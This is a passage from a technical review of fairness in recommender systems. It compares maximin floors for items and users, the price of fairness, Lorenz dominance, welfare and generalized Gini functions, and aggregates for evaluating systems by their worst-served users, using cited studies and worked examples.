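| Average over | Heater | DropoutNet | DeepMusic | KNN | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 |
| Worst 20% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0145 |
| All items | 0.0525 | 0.0552 | 0.0572 | 0.0646 | 0.0236 |

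Random order does by far the best for the worst-off 10% and 20% of providers, and the worst when all providers are counted. Its NDCG for users is 0.055, against 0.44–0.55 for the other rankings, so a platform that optimized only the worst-10% score could end up with a useless service. The conflict between that score and NDCG comes from prediction errors. A ranking by users' actual choices would have a worst-10% score of 0.139 and a perfect NDCG.

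With sparser data, even a large $n$ may not help. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, averaged over the bottom 80% of items because so many had a score of zero. On Amazon Electronics with top-20 lists, three recommenders still scored 0.0000. One of them, GoRec, gave 27.6% of all slots to 50 of the 12,601 new items and never showed 1,326. The size of an item's learned vector tracks its predicted popularity. Making these sizes more similar raised GoRec's score to 0.0004 and lowered users' NDCG by about 5%. An average over 80% of a catalogue describes the typical neglected item, so a system could raise the average without showing any of those 1,326 items.

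Zhu and colleagues rank new items only against each other, so a system can also do well on their metric while showing almost only old items. *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2025) makes this objection and studies how new and old items compete for limited attention.

### Unwanted items and divided accounts

In P-MMF, showing an item to people who don't want it counts as much as showing it to people who do. Providers that have fallen behind also get a bonus in the ranking. On Amazon Beauty with ten-item lists and $\lambda = 1$, an average-sized brand that is the only one at the minimum can receive a bonus of about 10, when relevance scores only run from 0 to 1. Its items would then rank above all others, however irrelevant they were. The bonus shrinks when many providers are tied for last, since they share it.

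Deldjoo and colleagues note that some items are unpopular because they are poor, and that researchers often leave unclear how much exposure such items should get. Zhu and colleagues' metric avoids this problem because it is calculated for each item using only the users who chose it, so it does not require exposure for an item that nobody wants. However, those users can be identified only afterwards, from records that an earlier recommender may have influenced.

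Maximin over providers also gives sellers a reason to open extra accounts. Suppose 100 sellers with equal weights share 1,000 slots, ten each. If one of them splits into five accounts, there are 104 accounts with about 9.6 slots each, and that seller gets about 48. Weights based on catalogue size remove this advantage, because five accounts with a fifth of the products each have the same total weight as one. But a seller can then gain just as much by listing every product five times. With either weighting, the platform has to identify accounts that share an owner and listings that duplicate each other before the minimum is a meaningful measure of fairness.

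### Owed support, or a healthy market?

In the P-MMF paper, Xu and colleagues mainly argue for maximin on market grounds: weak providers are the majority, need support to survive, and will leave without it. They also call maximin Rawls's principle, link it to a solution of the bargaining problem, and point to its use in computer networks, where it divides capacity between connections. Engineers can use the rule without arguing that a connection deserves bandwidth, so the network precedent shows that maximin is workable but leaves open whether a seller has a claim to attention.

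That argument makes an empirical claim, that providers with too little exposure leave the platform, and the evidence cited for it is thin. One source is *FairRec*, whose experiments measured exposure and user utility in computed lists, not whether sellers stayed. The other is a 2018 blog post about Amazon sellers' complaints. The LTP-MMF paper also cites Mladenov and colleagues, who model providers as leaving when they get too little support. Wang and colleagues separate the ethical reason for fairness from the platform's interest, and say only that niche providers may tend to leave. Testing the claim would take an experiment that randomly varied sellers' exposure and recorded who was still trading a year later.

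The two reasons can also call for different recommendations. Suppose three shops get 10, 90 and 95 showings a month, and each will close if it gets fewer than 100. The platform has 15 more showings to give out. Maximin gives all 15 to the first shop, and all three close. Giving 10 to the second and 5 to the third would keep both open. If the weakest shop is owed support, there may still be a case for helping it first. But a platform that wants to keep its sellers needs to know how close each one is to leaving and how much users would miss it. The lowest exposure is a poor measure of either.

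## Maximin for users and items at the same time

P-MMF raises the exposure of the worst-off provider but counts users only through their average relevance, so a few users can bear most of the loss in relevance. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) apply maximin to both users and items in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*. They set a floor for the worst-off item and then look for the policy under which the worst-off user does best.

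### Two minimums in one problem

The model has $m$ users, $n$ items and one recommendation per user, which the system may choose at random. Let $w_{ij}$ be the utility of recommending item $j$ to user $i$, such as the chance of a click, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the probability that the system does so. The user and the item both gain $w_{ij}$. The model then divides each party's expected utility by the most that party could get if the system ignored everyone else:

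$$U_i = \frac{\sum_j \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}}, \qquad I_j = \frac{\sum_i \rho_{ij} w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

A user's best case is to get their favorite item every time, and an item's best case is to reach every user. A user with a score of 0.8 gets 80% of the value their favorite item would give them.

The optimization problem is

$$\max_\rho \; \min_i U_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_j I_j \ge \gamma\, I^*_{\min}$$

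where $I^*_{\min}$ is the highest level to which any policy could raise the lowest item score. The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that level the platform guarantees. When $\gamma$ is 0 there is no floor, so every user gets their favorite and has a score of 1.

When $\gamma$ is 1, the strictest floor, all items must have the same score. Greenwood and colleagues prove this by noting that if any item scored above the minimum, the system could raise the minimum by moving some of that item's recommendations to the others. The system can therefore apply maximin for users only among policies that give all items equal scores.

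The price of fairness is the share of the worst-off user's score that this strictest floor takes away. Writing $U^*(\gamma)$ for the best achievable minimum among users,

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{U^*(0) - U^*(1)}{U^*(0)} = 1 - U^*(1)$$

Bertsimas and colleagues introduced the term "price of fairness" in 2011, and researchers have since applied it to different losses. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023), for example, uses it for the platform's loss. A price of 10% in one paper therefore can't be compared with 10% in another without knowing whose loss each paper measures.

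### Why diverse tastes make the floor cheap

Suppose a system has one folk song and one jazz song for 100 listeners. Folk fans value the folk song at 0.9 and the jazz song at 0.1, and jazz fans the reverse. Under the strictest floor, the model gives these results:

| Folk fans | Jazz fans | Score of each song | Score of the worst-off listener | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% |
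| 75 | 25 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 44% |

When the two groups are the same size, giving everyone their favorite already treats the songs equally, so the floor makes no one worse off. With only ten jazz fans and 90 folk fans, the jazz fans can't give the jazz song enough impact by themselves, so the folk fans must hear it about a third of the time. The jazz fans still always get their favorite, so only the folk fans are worse off. If everyone is a folk fan, the only way to treat the songs equally is to pick one at random.

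Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for any number of items and two groups with exactly opposite preferences, the price of fairness falls as the groups approach equal size. They call the favorable case "free fairness", but the theorem does not show that the price reaches zero. If the catalogue gains a third song that all 100 listeners value at 0.5, the price is 21% even with 50 fans of each genre, because both groups must hear the third song almost half the time. The floor has no price only if every item has an audience that likes it about as much as anything else in the catalogue.

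They advise platforms to apply item floors to the whole user base instead of separately within sub-markets, where tastes are more alike.

### Why newcomers can pay the most

A system with no data on a new user may assign them average tastes. Suppose there are 40 folk fans, 40 jazz fans and 20 newcomers. Ten of the newcomers are folk fans and ten are jazz fans. The third song is now a drone piece that everyone values at 0.2. The system's estimated values for each newcomer are 0.5 for folk, 0.5 for jazz and 0.2 for drone.

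Under the strictest floor, the system must play the drone piece to someone. The drone piece gains 0.2 from any listener, but the folk song loses 0.9 if the system takes it away from a folk fan and apparently only 0.5 if the system takes it away from a newcomer. Playing the drone piece to newcomers seems to hurt the folk song least, so the system does that every time. Each newcomer actually gets 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, a score of 0.22.

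Greenwood and colleagues define the price of misestimation as the share of the worst-off user's true score that is lost because the system optimizes with estimates. In the example it rises from 44% to 65%:

| | Worst-off score, all tastes known | Worst-off score, newcomers' tastes guessed | Price of misestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.00 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Strictest floor | 0.63 | 0.22 | 65% |

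The 0.56 comes from assuming that the system picks randomly between folk and jazz for newcomers, since its estimates for the two are tied. In the general theorem, a suitable policy keeps the price at or below 50% when there is no floor. With the strictest floor, the price can come arbitrarily close to 100% if each of the two known groups makes up more than $1/n$ of all users. The worst cases occur when the items that nobody prefers are worth almost nothing.

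Maximin for users does not help the newcomers here. Even by the system's own estimates, they are the worst-off listeners, with 0.2 out of 0.5, or 0.40. The strictest floor allows no policy that would treat them better, but a lower $\gamma$ would.

The same mechanism can affect users whose preferences are known but mild. Greenwood and colleagues cite Farastu, Mattei and Burke's argument that item fairness hurts flexible users the most, which gives people a reason to pretend their tastes are rigid.

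### A test on research papers

To measure these effects, Greenwood and colleagues built a prototype recommender for computer-science papers on the preprint site arXiv. They inferred readers' interests from 139,308 papers written before 2020 and recommended from the 14,307 uploaded in 2020. A reader's utility for a new paper was the highest similarity between the words of its abstract and those of any paper the reader had written, with rare words weighted more heavily.

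This is a rough stand-in for what a reader wants. Papers that a reader went on to cite had an average score of 0.124, compared with 0.041 for other papers, but the scores explained only about 9% of the variation in citations.

Without an item floor, more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given reader, even when there were as many readers as papers. To measure the loss caused by a floor, the researchers randomly drew 200 papers and 500 authors to serve as readers, solved the problem for 50 values of $\gamma$, and repeated this ten times. For comparison, they grouped 20,512 authors by similar interests into 41 clusters and drew all the readers from one cluster at a time.

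The item floor reduced the worst-off reader's utility fairly little until $\gamma$ reached about 0.9, after which the loss grew steeply. The price of fairness assumes a $\gamma$ of 1, so it overstates the loss under a slightly looser guarantee. As the theorem predicts, the loss was larger within clusters of similar readers than in the mixed population.

The results gave less support to the prediction about newcomers. The researchers treated a random 10% of readers as unknown and gave them the average tastes of the other 90%. These readers got poor recommendations even without a floor, and on average the floor did not increase the price of misestimation. The theorem describes a worst case with only two kinds of taste, where a guess between the two favorites is right half the time. Computer scientists have many specialties, so a guess based on the average is usually poor to begin with, and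 a floor can make it only a little worse.

This result depends partly on the choice of metric. In smaller tests with 20 papers and 40 authors, Greenwood and colleagues replaced the minimum with Nash welfare and then the sum of the three lowest scores. With both measures, diverse tastes still reduced the loss from the floor, but the price of misestimation rose as the floor approached its strictest level.

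### Lists of ten and groups of users

Greenwood and colleagues recommend one item per user, with probabilities. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis and colleagues extend the problem to whole lists. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if item $j$ is in user $i$'s list and 0 if not, and let $r_{ij}$ be its predicted relevance. Their maximin version is

$$\max_x \; \min_i \frac{\sum_j x_{ij} r_{ij}}{\max_j r_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = k, \quad \min_j \sum_i x_{ij} \ge \gamma E^*_{\min}$$

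where $E^*_{\min}$ is the highest minimum exposure that any set of lists could achieve. The floor now concerns exposure, so it doesn't matter who sees an item.

The paper also proposes a second objective that replaces the minimum over users with the mean, because maximin is sensitive to outliers and requires a lot of computation. The yes-or-no decisions already make the problem NP-hard, and exact solutions become impractical on large platforms.

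They found that a floor barely lowers mean utility with one-item lists but lowers it substantially with ten-item lists, whereas Greenwood and colleagues measured the loss to the worst-off user. With one item per user and no floor, every user scores 1, so when a floor is added, the worst-off user must lose at least as much as the average. A nearly unchanged mean could therefore hide large losses for a few users.

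Seputis and colleagues' first explanation for why fairness to items can leave users no worse off, that users far outnumber items, also needs correcting. In their example of 1,000 listeners and ten artists, equal exposure leaves listeners no worse off only if each artist is the favorite of 100 people. In the example with two songs, fairness to items reduced users' utility by 44% when everyone was a folk fan, and the loss would be the same with a million folk fans.

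Users also don't outnumber items in the paper's own data. The Amazon data have 10,000 of each, a simulated dataset has 1,000 of each, and MovieLens has 943 users and 1,680 films. If the experiment used all of MovieLens, 943 one-item lists could not show every film once, so the highest possible minimum for films was zero and meeting it required no tradeoff. The paper's later explanation, that fairness without a tradeoff depends on diverse preferences, agrees with the theorem and fits the other two datasets better.

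Seputis and colleagues also examined groups of users, such as people who favor the same film genre. Disadvantaged groups received 20–40% less relevance than advantaged ones, whether the mean or the individual minimum was maximized. They narrowed the gap by minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that here averages the losses of the worst-off few percent of groups. In their Amazon tests of different solution methods, the cutoff was 5% of 18 groups, which is less than one group. Minimizing CVaR is then the same as minimizing the loss of the worst-off group, which is maximin applied to groups.

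They argue that item floors can help the platform too. In a simulation where each item could be sold only once, a moderate floor ($\gamma$ of about 0.3 to 0.6) often increased the share of items sold, because fewer recommendations went to items that had already been sold. The simulated value of sales also rose, but they assumed that less popular items were worth more, and they warn that this gain is weak evidence about real revenue.

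### Served worst, or lost most

As with NDCG, dividing each user's utility by their best achievable value changes who counts as worst off. Maximin then protects the user who has lost the largest share of their own best, rather than the user with the lowest raw utility. Someone who drops from 0.9 to 0.6 then counts as worse off than someone who stays at 0.2 because the catalogue has nothing better for them.

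Greenwood and colleagues normalize users' utilities so that neither a user whom no item satisfies nor the scale of anyone's scores can distort the result. Items raise a similar problem. If everyone valued one song at 0.9 and another at 0.1, equalizing their raw impact would give the less popular song nine times as many slots.

Normalizing makes the units irrelevant but still requires an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that losing a fifth of one's best possible outcome is equally bad for everyone, whether that outcome is an ideal job or an acceptable song.

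With longer lists, the choice of divisor also matters. Seputis and colleagues divide the total relevance of $k$ items by that of the single best item, which keeps their results comparable with the one-item case but lets scores exceed 1. Suppose ten songs each have relevance 0.8 for Ann, while Ben has one song at 0.8 and nine at 0.1. With their best possible lists of ten, Ann scores 10 and Ben about 2.1. Ben counts as worst-off only because his tastes are narrower, although he has lost nothing. For their CVaR objective, they instead divide by the total relevance of the user's best list of $k$ items, which measures loss.

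Neither version matches Rawls's concern, though raw utility is closer in form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the difference principle requires the least advantaged to be better off than they would be under any alternative economic system. This compares how the worst-off fare under different systems, not how close each person comes to their own best outcome. Freeman (2024) disputes that the principle concerns the absolute position of the least advantaged and reads it as concerning their position relative to the more advantaged, which is still a comparison with other people.

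Both versions also take the minimum over individuals, whereas Rawls wrote about the least advantaged class. *Who are the least advantaged?* observes that most writers make the same substitution, although Rawls described a "limited aggregative principle". The class consists of people with low income and wealth, so it excludes a rich listener with obscure tastes, even one who gets bad recommendations.

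Normalized maximin is closer to the philosopher David Gauthier's account of morality as a bargain than to Rawls's theory. In Gauthier's account, each bargainer first claims the most they could get from cooperating, and they then agree on the division that minimizes the largest relative concession. If they would get nothing without an agreement, this is the same as maximizing the lowest normalized score. The rule is reasonable for dividing the loss from an item floor among users, since that loss is a concession they make. But it is poor at identifying users the platform serves badly, because a user who finds almost the whole catalogue worthless still gets a perfect score if they receive the best of it.

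## Lorenz curves and welfare functions between the average and the minimum

Maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off person, and an average can hide a few people whom the system serves badly. Economists who study inequality use a tool that avoids both problems, the generalized Lorenz curve. It lines people up from worst-off to best-off and plots the running total of their utilities:

$$U_k = u_{(1)} + u_{(2)} + \dots + u_{(k)}$$

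If four listeners have utilities of 2, 3, 5 and 10, the curve passes through 2, 5, 10 and 20. Its first point is the minimum and its last is the total. It climbs slowly at first and steeply at the end, whereas equal utilities would give a straight line.

One distribution Lorenz-dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher at one point or more.

| System | Utilities | Generalized Lorenz curve |
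|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 2, 5, 10, 20 |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 12 | 2, 5, 10, 22 |
| C | 3, 3, 5, 9 | 3, 6, 11, 20 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4, 8, 12, 17 |
| E | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

B dominates A because it gives the best-off listener more and takes nothing from anyone. C dominates A because it moves one unit from the best-off listener to the worst-off. Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, present these as two principles: make people better off whenever this harms no one, and otherwise give priority to the worst-off. Dominance combines them. If it doesn't matter who holds which utility, any distribution can be turned into one that dominates it through a series of gains that harm no one and transfers from better-off to worse-off people.

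Every other system dominates E, although E is perfectly equal. An ordinary Lorenz curve, which divides by the total, and the Gini index would both make E look ideal. Dividing by the total can change the comparison for users, whose total utility can vary, but not for items if their utility is exposure, because the number of slots is fixed.

*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, by the four researchers who proposed the envy audit, applies this to recommenders by drawing one curve for users and another for items. It defines a ranking policy as fair if it is Lorenz-efficient, meaning that no other policy raises either curve at any point without lowering one of them elsewhere.

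### One parameter from the sum to leximin

To find such policies, Do and colleagues maximize a welfare function:

$$W = (1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{users } i} \psi(u_i, \alpha_1) + \lambda \sum_{\text{items } j} \psi(e_j, \alpha_2)$$

Here $e_j$ is the exposure of item $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of items against users. The function $\psi(x,\alpha)$ is $x^\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is positive, $\log x$ if it is zero, and $-x^\alpha$ if it is negative. When $\alpha$ is below 1, $\psi$ is concave, so an extra unit of utility counts for more the less a person already has. With $\alpha$ at 1, the function is the plain sum, and with $\alpha$ at 0 it is Nash welfare. The lower $\alpha$ is, the more priority goes to the worst-off:

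| $\alpha$ | Value of a small gain at utility 1, compared with the same gain at utility 4 | Best of systems A to E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | B |
| 0 | 4 times as much | C |
| −2 | 64 times as much | D |

As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the best policy approaches leximin. For items, the proof also requires $\lambda$ to approach 1 at a matching rate. Otherwise the items' terms can shrink towards zero, so that the users' terms determine the best policy.

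If $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1 and both $\alpha$'s are below 1, every policy that maximizes $W$ is Lorenz-efficient. An increasing, strictly concave function always gives a higher total for a distribution that dominates another, so a dominated policy can't maximize $W$.

### Computing the rankings

An item's exposure depends on every user's list, so the system can't choose the lists one at a time. Writing out the probability of every item in every position for every user would take about 12 billion numbers for 1,900 users and 2,500 items. Do and colleagues avoid this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for maximizing concave functions:

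1. Start by ranking items by relevance for each user.
2. Compute everyone's current utility and every item's current exposure.
3. Give each item a new score for each user and sort each user's list by it.
4. Mix the new rankings into the old ones with probability $2/(t+2)$ at step $t$, and return to step 2.

With both $\alpha$'s at 0, the score in step 3 is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{r_{ij}}{u_i} + \frac{\lambda}{e_j}$$

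where $r_{ij}$ is the relevance of item $j$ to user $i$. The second term is a bonus for items with little exposure, and the first protects users with low utility. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, and both Ann and Ben value a hit song at 0.8 and a neglected one at 0.6. The songs' exposures are 100 and 20. Ann's utility is 2, so (leaving out the common factor of 0.5) the hit scores $0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41$ for her and the neglected song $0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35$. Ben's utility is 8, so for him the scores are 0.11 and 0.125. Ann gets the hit first, and Ben, who is better served overall, gets the neglected song first. P-MMF also gives bonuses to neglected providers, but it doesn't adjust for how well each user is doing.

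Each step needs only one sort per user, and the shortfall from the best possible welfare shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

### Penalties that make people worse off

A common alternative is to maximize users' total utility minus a penalty for unfair exposure. One version penalizes deviations from the rule that exposure should be proportional to relevance, which Saito and Joachims also criticized. Do and colleagues prove that this penalty can reduce users' utility while making exposure more unequal.

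The example works with any number of users. Take 101 songs and 101 listeners with one slot each. Each listener has a different favorite, which they value at 1. The first 100 listeners also value the last listener's favorite at 0.5, and all other values are zero. If the system plays everyone their favorite, every listener has a utility of 1 and every song has an exposure of 1, so utility and exposure are both perfectly equal and total utility is as high as possible. But the last song has a total relevance of 51, and each of the others has a total of 1, so the proportional target gives the last song 34.1 of the 101 slots and each of the others 0.67. Under a penalty strong enough to enforce the target, the first 100 listeners hear the last song a third of the time, and their utility falls to 0.83. As the number of listeners and songs grows, the loss in total utility approaches one-sixth.

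One song does gain here. Someone who thinks broad appeal earns exposure could reply that the song deserves its 34 slots, and that inequality between items is acceptable if their merits differ. The proof is therefore stronger against those who defend the penalty as a way to protect users or small producers.

The second example has no such winner. On a dating site, Ann could match with Ben or Cleo, Dan could match with Eve, and no other pair can match. Each person sees one profile, and a person's utility counts the matches they may get from seeing that profile and from being shown to others. Without a penalty for unequal utility, the best policy gives Ann 3, Dan and Eve 2 each, and Ben and Cleo 1.5 each. Ann can match only with Ben or Cleo, so her utility is always the sum of theirs, and the three can be equal only at zero. A large enough penalty therefore leads the system to show everyone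 people with whom they have no chance. All five end up with zero utility, including Ben and Cleo, who were the worst off to begin with.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to strict equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that machine-learning researchers have adopted strict equality by default and that enforcing it between groups causes avoidable harm to everyone. It also cites Campbell Brown, who challenges those who make the objection to explain what it means for one outcome to be better than another "in a respect". An egalitarian can say that zero for everyone is better in respect of equality but still much worse overall.

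The argument is weaker against some penalties than others. When items are songs or films, a penalty for unequal exposure can't reduce total exposure, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty behaves fairly well. But it does nothing to stop the resulting loss from falling on the worst-off users.

### Results against FairRec and the penalties

The main experiment used about 1,900 Last.fm users and the 2,500 artists with the most listeners, and recommended 40 artists to each user. Do and colleagues treated predicted relevance as true, so the results compare ranking methods but don't measure the quality of the predictions.

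When item exposure was very uneven, all the methods gave users about the same total utility. At a Gini index of item exposure of 0.5 or lower, the welfare function with both $\alpha$'s at 0 gave users more total utility than FairRec or either exposure penalty at the same index. The worst-off 10% and 25% of users did about as well under FairRec, so the welfare function's advantage went to better-off users. Its Gini index for users was therefore slightly higher, although no part of the population was noticeably worse off. Setting $\alpha_1$ to −2 did the most for the worst-off users but lowered total utility.

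The ranking of methods depends on the inequality measure. When the researchers replaced the Gini index with the standard deviation of exposure, the equal-exposure penalty gave the best tradeoff with total utility, because that penalty is a standard deviation. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, note more generally that no fairness measure is universally accepted and that different measures can lead to very different decisions.

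The loss from prioritizing the worst-off was much clearer in a test on Twitter data, where the task was to suggest which of 13,000 users might follow each other. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but total utility fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. The other nine-tenths lost about 67 units for each unit that the worst-off tenth gained. Few people would accept that exchange without knowing how much a unit matters to each group.

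At less extreme settings, the welfare function did better than a penalty for unequal utility. Wherever total utility stayed above half its maximum, the welfare function gave more utility to the worst-off 10% and the worst-off 25% for the same total. The advantage was less consistent on a smaller network of 800 members of the review site Epinions.

### Putting weights on the curve

The family above can't produce every Lorenz-efficient policy. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, fill the gap with generalized Gini welfare functions, which weight people by their rank in the distribution:

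$$g_w(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0$$

Equal weights give the sum, and weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the minimum. Weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to the ordinary Gini index and give the average height of the four points on the Lorenz curve. With these weights, system D scores 10.25, C scores 10 and B scores 9.75. Nash welfare is highest for C, so two reasonable compromises between the sum and the minimum lead to different choices.

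Every generalized Gini function is a weighted sum of points on the curve, so a platform can state its priorities directly, for example by putting extra weight on the total for the worst-off quarter of users. Do and Usunier prove that strictly decreasing weights for both users and items always yield a Lorenz-efficient policy, and that every Lorenz-efficient policy is optimal for some choice of weights. The first guarantee doesn't cover maximin, which gives zero weight to everyone but the worst-off. Maximin can therefore select a dominated policy when several policies have the same minimum.

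These functions are harder to maximize because a person's weight jumps when they overtake someone else. The researchers smooth out the jumps, but the error then shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of $1/t$. On MovieLens data with 15,000 users and 15,000 films, they ran 50,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for the earlier family. Their method gave the best tradeoffs in the tests, which they say was expected because they scored each test by the quantity their method maximized. The experiments show that the algorithm works at this scale, but they don't establish which weights are fair.

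Other researchers have extended these ideas to systems that learn. Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking*, maximize such functions while learning users' tastes from their reactions, and prove that the average loss from not knowing those tastes in advance shrinks towards zero. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) builds rank-based weights into the training of a ranking model, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) applies Lorenz dominance outside recommendation. For dating and hiring sites, *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* adds a parameter that shifts the objective between the expected number of matches and Nash welfare, but does not extend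 it towards leximin.

### Where the curves cross

Dominance is useful because people with different principles can accept it. Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The measurement of welfare change*, describe a theorem that Shorrocks and Kakwani proved independently in the 1980s. One distribution's generalized Lorenz curve lies above another's exactly when the first ranks higher under every welfare function that increases with each person's utility and favors transfers from better-off to worse-off people. Someone who cares mostly about the total and someone who cares mostly about the worst-off can therefore agree that C is better than A.

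They can't settle the choice between B, C and D this way, because each pair of curves crosses, as is common. Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad (2014) note in *A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* that several studies have found dominance to be of limited use for ranking real income distributions. They propose tests that are easier to pass than dominance and can therefore rank some distributions whose curves cross. One series gives more emphasis to differences near the bottom, which a follower of Rawls would find more natural, and another to differences near the top. In their two applications, the first test in the top-sensitive series ranked nearly all the distributions, while the first test in the bottom-sensitive series settled few of the open cases.

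Besides the problem of crossing curves, Lorenz efficiency has another limit in recommender systems, which have one curve for users and one for items. Giving every user their best list produces the highest possible user curve. If there are no ties in relevance, any other policy lowers that curve, so ranking purely by relevance is Lorenz-efficient. Lorenz efficiency rules out needless harm, but it allows a platform to give items no weight. Ranking by relevance would count as fair even if all 1,000 users saw the same ten songs and the other 4,990 got no exposure.

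Setting $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or the Gini weights is therefore still a moral choice. Do and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the system, and Bossert and Dutta see no firm ethical reason to prefer one set of Gini weights to another. Choosing $\lambda$ is especially hard because it requires deciding how much a listener's enjoyment counts against an artist's exposure.

Do and colleagues warn that their approach depends on comparing how well off different users are, and that clicks or likes may not support such comparisons. When both $\alpha$'s are 0, rescaling one user's scores doesn't change the best policy, but it can still change whether one policy dominates another.

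## Ranking systems by their worst-served users

When the Lorenz curves of two systems cross, choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give the worst-off users. Most evaluators of recommenders make that decision by default when they score each user's list and pick the system with the highest average. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) argues that averaging is itself a moral choice, a form of utilitarianism, and proposes also ranking systems by how well they treat the users they serve worst.

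### What the average assumes

To evaluate a recommender system, researchers score each user's list with a metric such as NDCG, then combine the scores with an aggregate such as the mean. They can check the metric by asking people which of two lists they prefer, but no data about users can settle whether the aggregate ranks systems correctly. For example, suppose three users score 1, 0 and 0 under one system and 0.3 each under another. The mean favors the first system, 0.33 to 0.30, although two of its three users score 0.

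In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) use two pairs of search systems to show that averages can obscure how much results change for individual queries. In the first pair, the means differed by 0.003, which was statistically significant, but no query's score changed by more than 0.04, so users would probably not have noticed. In the second pair, the means differed by 0.06, which was not significant, but the changes for individual queries ranged from −0.6 to 0.4.

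Diaz's case for looking at the worst-served users comes from librarianship. The code of ethics in the American Library Association's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies* promises "the highest level of service to all library users" and equitable access. A library that served most users very well but turned the rest away would break this promise, however high its average level of service. Diaz also cites the information scientist Johannes Britz, who used Rawls to argue for judging access to information by how well it serves the worst-served people.

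The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Equal access is a reason not to rank systems by the average alone, but it could equally support a guaranteed minimum for everyone, or equal service. Hoffmann (2014), in *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice*, notes that writers who applied Rawls to information had focused almost exclusively on rights of access and information as a basic good. But two readers with the same right to use a catalogue can get very different results from it. Diaz does not reject the mean, and grants that it may suit a company whose revenue depends on total use.

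### Eight aggregates and three properties

Diaz tests eight aggregates against three properties. The Pareto property requires an aggregate to prefer a system that is better than another for at least one user and worse for none. Average utilitarianism requires it to prefer the system with the higher mean. The difference principle, which Diaz defines as maximin (this may or may not be faithful to Rawls), requires it to prefer the system with the higher minimum. No aggregate can have both of the last two properties, because they require conflicting rankings in the three-user example above.

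Several of the aggregates come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams run their search systems on shared sets of queries. Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, found the geometric mean promising for emphasizing queries with poor results. The geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, so it ranks systems as Nash welfare does. Lower-quartile area is the average of the lowest score, the mean of the lowest two, the mean of the lowest three and so on, up to the mean of the worst-scoring quarter. Success at ten is the share of users with at least one relevant item in their top ten. Risk-penalized gain compares a system with a baseline and gives losses more weight than gains.

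| Aggregate | Pareto property | Average utilitarianism | Difference principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | no | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | no | yes |
| Mean | yes | yes | no |
| Geometric mean | yes | no | no |
| Lower-quartile area | no | no | no |
| Success at ten | no | no | no |
| Risk-penalized gain, symmetric | yes | yes | no |
| Gini index | no | no | no |

Diaz gives small counterexamples for most of the failures. In each row below, system A is better by the property in the last column, but the aggregate does not rank it higher.

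| Aggregate | Scores under A | Scores under B | Verdict | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0.8, 0.1 | tie | Pareto |
| Mean | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | B | difference principle |
| Geometric mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | B | difference principle |
| Lower-quartile area | 0.1 and 0.05, plus six others | 0.3 and 0, plus the same six | B | difference principle |
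| Gini index | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | B | all three |

In the lower-quartile example, the worst-served quarter of the eight users is two users. A scores 0.0625, the average of 0.05 and 0.075, and B scores 0.075, the average of 0 and 0.15. The measure also violates the Pareto property because it ignores the other six users. The Gini example is the most damaging because B is worse for every user.

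Success at ten ignores any improvement within the top ten, such as moving Ann's only relevant song from tenth place to first. Risk-penalized gain fails because its extra weight on losses cancels out. Its ranking of two systems can depend on which one is the baseline, so Diaz computes it both ways and subtracts, which leaves a multiple of the difference in means.

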